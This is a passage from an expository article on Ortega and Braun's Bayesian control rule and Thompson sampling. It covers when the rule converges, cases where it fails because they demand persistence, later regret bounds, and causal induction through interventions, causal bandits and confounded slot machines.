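The rule came within about 2.5 percent of policy iteration on the random problems, but these problems are easy to explore because every action can lead from any state to any other. Ortega and Braun mention two more advanced algorithms, E³ and R-max, which are proven to achieve near-optimal reward in polynomial time, but do not include them in the comparison.

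### When the agent converges on the right policy

The 2010 paper also proves that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the right expert. The proof covers a finite list of environments that includes the true one, and it requires two conditions, boundedness and consistency.

The proof uses a running total for each wrong θ. Each observation adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the true θ to its probability under the wrong θ. If the total goes to infinity, the posterior probability of the wrong θ goes to zero. But the total grows only while the predictions under the two θs differ, which depends on what the agent is doing.

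Boundedness means that, with high probability, these totals stay within a fixed distance of their averages. The posterior probability of the true θ then stays above some positive level. The agent therefore keeps returning to the right policy, and eventually follows it for any given number of steps in a row. These runs eliminate every θ whose predictions keep failing under that policy.

The agent may be unable to rule out a wrong θ that makes the same predictions as the true one while the agent follows the right policy. Consistency requires any such θ to have the same policy as the true one, so that confusing them does no harm.

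Even simple bandit problems can violate both conditions. In an ordinary bandit with noisy payouts, the fluctuations grow roughly with the square root of the number of pulls, so they are not bounded. For a violation of consistency, suppose arm A is known to pay half the time, and arm B pays either one time in ten or nine times in ten. If B is the poor arm, the right policy is to pull only A, which gives no information about B. The two hypotheses then predict the same results under the right policy but have different best arms. The agent still learns which hypothesis is true, because each time it draws the wrong one it pulls B and sees the result. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Ortega and Braun acknowledged in 2014 that boundedness would have to be weakened to cover most real problems.

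### Environments that demand persistence

Ortega and Braun themselves give the clearest example of the rule failing. In one environment, the agent gets a reward only after k consecutive A actions, and a single B sends it back to the start. In the other, the roles of A and B are swapped. The two environments are equally likely, and the agent observes nothing until it completes k identical actions in a row.

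A Bayes-optimal agent picks one action and repeats it. After k steps it has either received a reward or learned that it should use the other action. The Bayesian control rule draws a new θ at every step, and its posterior stays at one half, so it chooses A or B with equal probability each time. It needs 2ᵏ − 1 steps on average to produce k identical actions in a row. For k = 10 that is 1,023 steps instead of 10, and for k = 20 more than a million instead of 20.

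The relative-entropy theorem still holds here. Until the agent completes a run of k, its score rises by one bit per step because it doesn't know which action the expert would take. No other agent has a lower score, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score is low. The example also limits the explanation Ortega and Braun give for their bandit results. They argue that active information gathering improves only the early phase because every method needs the same amount of data, but here the early phase can last longer than the time the agent has.

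An obvious remedy is to keep one draw of θ for several steps. If the agent holds a draw for k steps from the start, it identifies the environment as fast as the Bayes-optimal agent. But the agent needs some idea of how long to hold a draw, and no fixed period works in every environment. Ortega and Braun consider a version in which the required run of identical choices grows with time t as 10√t. A Bayes-optimal agent finishes its run after 100 steps, when t and 10√t are equal. An agent that redraws at every step needs a run of at least 100 and will almost certainly never succeed. Any fixed holding period also eventually becomes too short.

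Persistence also doesn't help when the agent needs an action that no expert would take. For example, one of 100 doors might hide a prize, and a sign might show which one. An expert who knows where the prize is has no reason to read the sign, so none of the policies includes reading it. The rule opens about 50 doors on average before it finds the prize, while a Bayes-optimal agent that is penalized for each wrong door would read the sign first if the penalty for reading it is small.

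### Later guarantees

Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013) later built persistence into the method in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. They studied tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, with the agent keeping one θ until each restart. With S states, A actions and τ steps per episode, the expected loss over T steps grows no faster than τS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

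Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) dropped the restarts in *Thompson Sampling Is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Their agent keeps each draw for as long as future rewards matter appreciably under its discounting. They proved that its expected future reward approaches, on average, the best achievable from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard by doing as well as the trap allows. To bound how much reward the agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start, they had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

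The guarantees are stronger for bandits. Gopalan, Mannor and Mansour (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Complex Online Problems*, assume a discrete prior that gives the true model some probability, and prove that the loss grows only logarithmically with time. Bubeck and Liu, in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, show that with K arms and n pulls, the loss averaged over the prior is at most 14√(nK) for any prior. For some priors, no algorithm can get below √(nK)/20. The upper bound is not very informative for short runs. For the ten arms and 1,000 pulls of the 2010 simulation, it allows a loss of 1,400 rewards, when at most 1,000 can be won. After a million pulls, it limits the loss to about 4.4 percent of a reward per pull.

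Thompson sampling can fail against an opponent. In the 2013 matching-pennies simulation, two Thompson samplers settled at the equilibrium, but this result doesn't hold for games in general. In *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, O'Donoghue and Lattimore study a class of problems that includes zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They show that in some cases Thompson sampling's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

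Researchers have recently studied how much of the probability model the method needs. In *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the approach of generating unseen outcomes to decisions that depend on context, such as which user is visiting a site. The accuracy of the agent's uncertainty estimates then depends on the quality of a generative model trained beforehand.

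*MINTS* (Wang, 2026) uses a prior only over which option is best. For each option, the method considers the parameter values under which that option is best, finds the ones that make the data most likely, and uses that likelihood as the evidence for the option. Suppose arm A has won 6 of 10 pulls and arm B 9 of 10. If B is best, the best-fitting values are the observed rates, 0.6 and 0.9. If A is best, the best fit gives both arms a rate of 0.75 and makes the data about 3.5 times less likely. With equal prior probabilities, B is therefore the best arm with probability 0.78. The designer no longer needs a prior over the payout probabilities, which makes it easier to impose constraints on how the options relate.

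## Finding out what causes what by acting

In the bandits and grids described so far, the possible environments share one causal order and differ only in parameters such as how often an arm gives a reward. Environments can also differ in which variable causes which. The policies for these environments may manipulate different variables, and an agent that follows the Bayesian control rule learns the direction of cause and effect while it pursues its goal. Researchers call this inference causal induction.

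### Two gene sites

In the 2014 article, Ortega and Braun take their example from medicine. A treatment acts on two gene sites, X and Y, each of which can be on or off. The two sites tend to be in the same state, but nobody knows whether X influences Y or Y influences X. The goal is to have Y on. Manipulating X is much cheaper and easier, so if X causes Y, the policy is to manipulate X. If Y causes X, changing X does nothing to Y, so the policy is to manipulate Y directly.

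Here θ has two possible values, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", each with a prior probability of 1/2. In both cases, the cause is on half the time, and the effect matches the cause with probability 3/4. The 2013 preprint uses the same numbers for a box with a green and a red light bulb, an example from Ortega's *Bayesian Causal Induction* (2011).

### Why one causal graph is not enough

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The two hypotheses have different graphs, X → Y and Y → X. A single graph can't represent both, because the variable θ would have to determine which way an arrow points, and a variable in a graph can only influence the values of other variables. Drawing both arrows creates a loop, which standard causal graphs don't allow.

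Ortega and Braun therefore use a probability tree, a branching diagram of events in causal order. The first branching determines θ. On the branch for "X causes Y", the next branching determines X and the one after that determines Y. On the other branch, Y comes before X. The probability of a complete path is the product of the probabilities along it.

To intervene on X, one finds every point in the tree where X gets its value and gives the chosen value a probability of 1. Everything earlier on the path stays the same, so on the branch where Y comes first, forcing X on doesn't change the probability of Y.

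*Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, including Ortega, 2020) gives general procedures for conditioning and intervening on such trees. The drawback of trees is their size. Ten independent on-off variables need only ten probabilities in a graph, but the corresponding tree has 1,024 end points. An agent can instead keep a list of separate graphs with a probability for each, and the arithmetic is the same. The tree's advantage is that θ becomes an ordinary variable in the same model as X and Y.

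### Seeing and switching

The weight of each hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability of whatever counts as evidence:

| What happens | Weight of "X causes Y" | Weight of "Y causes X" | Resulting belief that X causes Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees both sites on | 1/2 · 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/16 | 1/2 · 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/16 | 1/2 |
| The agent switches X on | 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
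| It then sees Y on | 1/2 · 1 · 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/4 | 3/5 |
| Or it then sees Y off | 1/2 · 1 · 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/3 |

Seeing both sites on doesn't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because both hypotheses give this outcome the same probability. Switching X on doesn't show this by itself either, but the hypotheses then give different probabilities for Y. The probability that Y is on is 3/4 if X causes Y, but still only 1/2 if Y causes X.

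The order of the steps matters. If the agent sees that Y is on before it forces X on, it learns nothing about which hypothesis is true, because without intervention Y is on half the time under both.

The rule treats both the agent's choice of site and the state it sets there as interventions. The agent manipulates X only if it has sampled the hypothesis "X causes Y" from its beliefs. Counting this choice as evidence would be an extreme case of self-delusion, because the agent would become certain that X causes Y before looking at Y, and no later result could change its mind.

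### The simulation and its limits

Ortega and Braun simulated ten runs under each true hypothesis. In every round the agent drew a θ, manipulated the corresponding site and then observed the state of both sites. It identified the true direction with high confidence in both cases. Based on the numbers above, an experiment adds about 0.2 bits of evidence on average, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes roughly 35 experiments.

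The test was easy, with two variables, two hypotheses and probabilities that the agent knew in advance. It also doesn't show that knowing the causal direction helps the agent achieve its goal. In the 2014 article, manipulating a site turns it on half the time and off half the time. Y is then on half the time whichever site the agent manipulates and whichever hypothesis is true, so the cheaper site is always the better choice. The direction would matter more if the agent could reliably switch a site on. Switching X on would turn Y on with probability 3/4 if X causes Y, but only 1/2 if Y causes X.

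The agent also never looks for the most informative experiment. This costs it little here because manipulating either site is about equally informative. In general, some interventions are much more informative than others, as Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, shows. If an agent forces X to the value x and then sees Y take the value y, the odds that X causes Y change by the factor

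P(y | x) / P(y).

For the gene sites this is 3/2 if Y is on and 1/2 if Y is off. An intervention that leaves every value of Y as likely as before gives no evidence about the direction. Herlau's method picks the intervention with the largest expected gain in evidence. In simulations where each variable had eight possible values, one intervention chosen this way gave about twice as much evidence as one chosen at random.

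*Active learning of causal probability trees* (Herlau, 2022) extends the method to more hypotheses and tests it on a database of real cause-and-effect pairs. Starting from 50 passive observations, the method needed about 19 interventions to find the causal direction, compared with 31 when interventions were chosen at random. However, Herlau's agent has no goal other than finding this direction. The comparison is with random experiments, so it doesn't show how much evidence a Thompson sampler would gain.

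### What the agent has to assume

Herlau's agent doesn't know the probabilities in advance and estimates them from passive observations. These observations can't reveal the causal direction, but they make later interventions more informative because the agent knows better how often Y is on with and without X. When the effect always matches the cause, the evidence from the first intervention grows with the logarithm of the number of earlier observations.

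The claim that passive data carry no information about causal direction is an assumption. It holds for the gene sites because Ortega and Braun gave both hypotheses the same joint probabilities. Herlau has to choose the prior specifically to preserve this property, and acknowledges that the assumption is "not innocent". Other researchers infer direction from passive data alone by assuming, for example, that the causal mechanism contains only limited randomness.

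With further assumptions, an agent can apply what it has learned to something it has never tried. Ortega connects the box of light bulbs to a second device with a green and a red spinner. If the only possibilities are that green causes red in both devices or red causes green in both, then switching on the green bulb and seeing the red bulb light up raises the probability that the green spinner controls the red spinner to 3/5, although nobody has touched the spinners. If all four combinations of directions are equally likely, the probability for the spinners stays at 1/2. The agent can therefore extrapolate only because the hypotheses are restricted, and Ortega leaves open where such restrictions should come from.

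### Causal bandits

In a causal bandit, each arm is an intervention on a system of connected variables, and the reward is one of these variables. Most researchers in this field assume the agent already knows the causal graph. The agent tries to find the best intervention, and the graph helps because the agent can use a result from one arm to learn about others.

Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, use Thompson sampling in this way. In their example, a patient's age influences both the treatment and the outcome. The agent can give the treatment, withhold it or leave the choice to the usual process. The chance of a good outcome if the agent gives the treatment is

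P(good | do(treat)) = Σ_age P(good | treat, age) · P(age).

The agent learns about the distribution of ages from every patient, whichever arm it chose. It also learns how the treatment works at each age from patients who received it through the usual process. In this example, θ consists of all the conditional probabilities in the graph. The agent draws a complete set of them from its posterior and picks the best intervention for that set, so the method is the general rule applied to the case where every θ has the same graph.

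The method requires the full graph and assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Elahi and colleagues prove that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the worst case, sharing information between arms brings no benefit, because their model includes ordinary bandits with unrelated arms. They also develop a second method that, unlike Thompson sampling, weighs the immediate loss from an action against what the action would reveal about the best decision. Both methods did better than earlier ones on simulated problems. An earlier causal version of Thompson sampling, from 2020, required the agent to know even more in advance, including how each intervention affects the direct causes of the reward.

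*Bayesian Causal Bandits with Backdoor Adjustment Prior* (Huang and Zhou, 2023) comes closer to the problem of the gene sites because its agent doesn't know the graph. Its example is a farmer who wants a better crop and knows that temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture matter, but not how they influence one another. The farmer can change one factor per season and has records from earlier seasons. The agent keeps a probability for each possible graph, updates these probabilities with the records and its own experiments, and averages its reward estimates over the graphs. As in the rule, when the agent sets a variable itself, the value doesn't count as evidence about that variable's causes.

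The number of possible graphs soon becomes a problem as variables are added. Two variables allow three graphs without loops, including the one with no arrow. The farmer's four variables allow 543, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Huang and Zhou reduce the work by considering only the possible direct causes of each variable the agent can manipulate. They still assume there are no hidden confounders.

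An agent may not need to identify the causal graph. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, start from a set of graphs that passive data can't tell apart, such as X → Y and Y → X. Before the agent experiments, their method finds the sets of variables on which an intervention could be best in at least one of these graphs, so the agent can ignore the rest. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) goes further and treats learning the graph as a poor way to maximize reward. This fits the Bayesian control rule, in which a causal question matters for action only if its answer changes the policy.

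### When the agent's inclination is informative

Hidden confounders can make observational data misleading. In one of Park and Lee's examples, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, compared with 37.5 percent on treatment 1. But if everyone received treatment 0, 40 percent would recover, compared with 30 percent if everyone received treatment 1. An agent that assigns the treatments itself would discover that treatment 0 works better overall.

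Experimenting is not always enough, however. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines that adjust their payouts to the gambler. Two hidden factors matter: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. Together they determine which machine the gambler feels like playing, marked here with an asterisk:

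| Chance of winning | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 percent of the time. An inspector who sends people to machines at random finds that each machine pays 30 percent of the time, the legal minimum. A gambler who always plays the machine they are not inclined to choose wins 45 percent of the time, and even someone who saw both hidden factors could do no better.

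Ordinary Thompson sampling learns that both machines pay 30 percent, which is correct but of no use for choosing between them. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, its loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of pulls. Bareinboim and colleagues compared it with a version that takes the inclination into account and with their own method, Causal Thompson Sampling, which also starts from records of how gamblers fared when they followed their inclinations. In a second casino, watching gamblers favors machine 1 and a randomized trial favors machine 2, while the best strategy is again to go against the inclination. The table gives the average number of wins lost over 1,000 pulls, compared with the best possible play:

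| Method | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Thompson sampling with the inclination as context | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply taking note of the inclination. The rest could come from Causal Thompson Sampling's use of the records, from the way it shifts its draws towards the arm that currently looks better, or both. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

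The casino only appears to contradict the premise that an agent's own actions carry no evidence about θ. The gambler's impulse to play machine 1 reveals something about the hidden factors because they cause it, just as the weather moves a barometer. But the gambler notices this impulse before acting, so it is an observation, and its likelihood belongs in the calculation. If the agent then chooses which machine to play using only the impulse and its past experience, the pull adds no further evidence and the rule can treat it as an intervention.

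The casino then fits the general setting, with θ as a list of four payout probabilities, one for each combination of inclination and machine. The policy for each θ is to play the machine that is more likely to pay out given the current inclination. Bareinboim and colleagues credit Ortega and Braun's 2010 paper as one of the few works to discuss actions in bandits as interventions.

The premise does fail if the inclination influences the pull and the agent doesn't record it. Suppose a gambler in the first casino follows the impulse half the time and otherwise flips a coin. Three quarters of the pulls then go to the machine the gambler felt like playing. In the gambler's records, each machine pays 22.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.45), although a randomly assigned player would win 30 percent of the time. A program that draws its actions with a random-number generator avoids this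 problem. People often can't be sure they have avoided it, so Bareinboim and colleagues propose interrupting them just before they act and recording what they were about to do before choosing the action.
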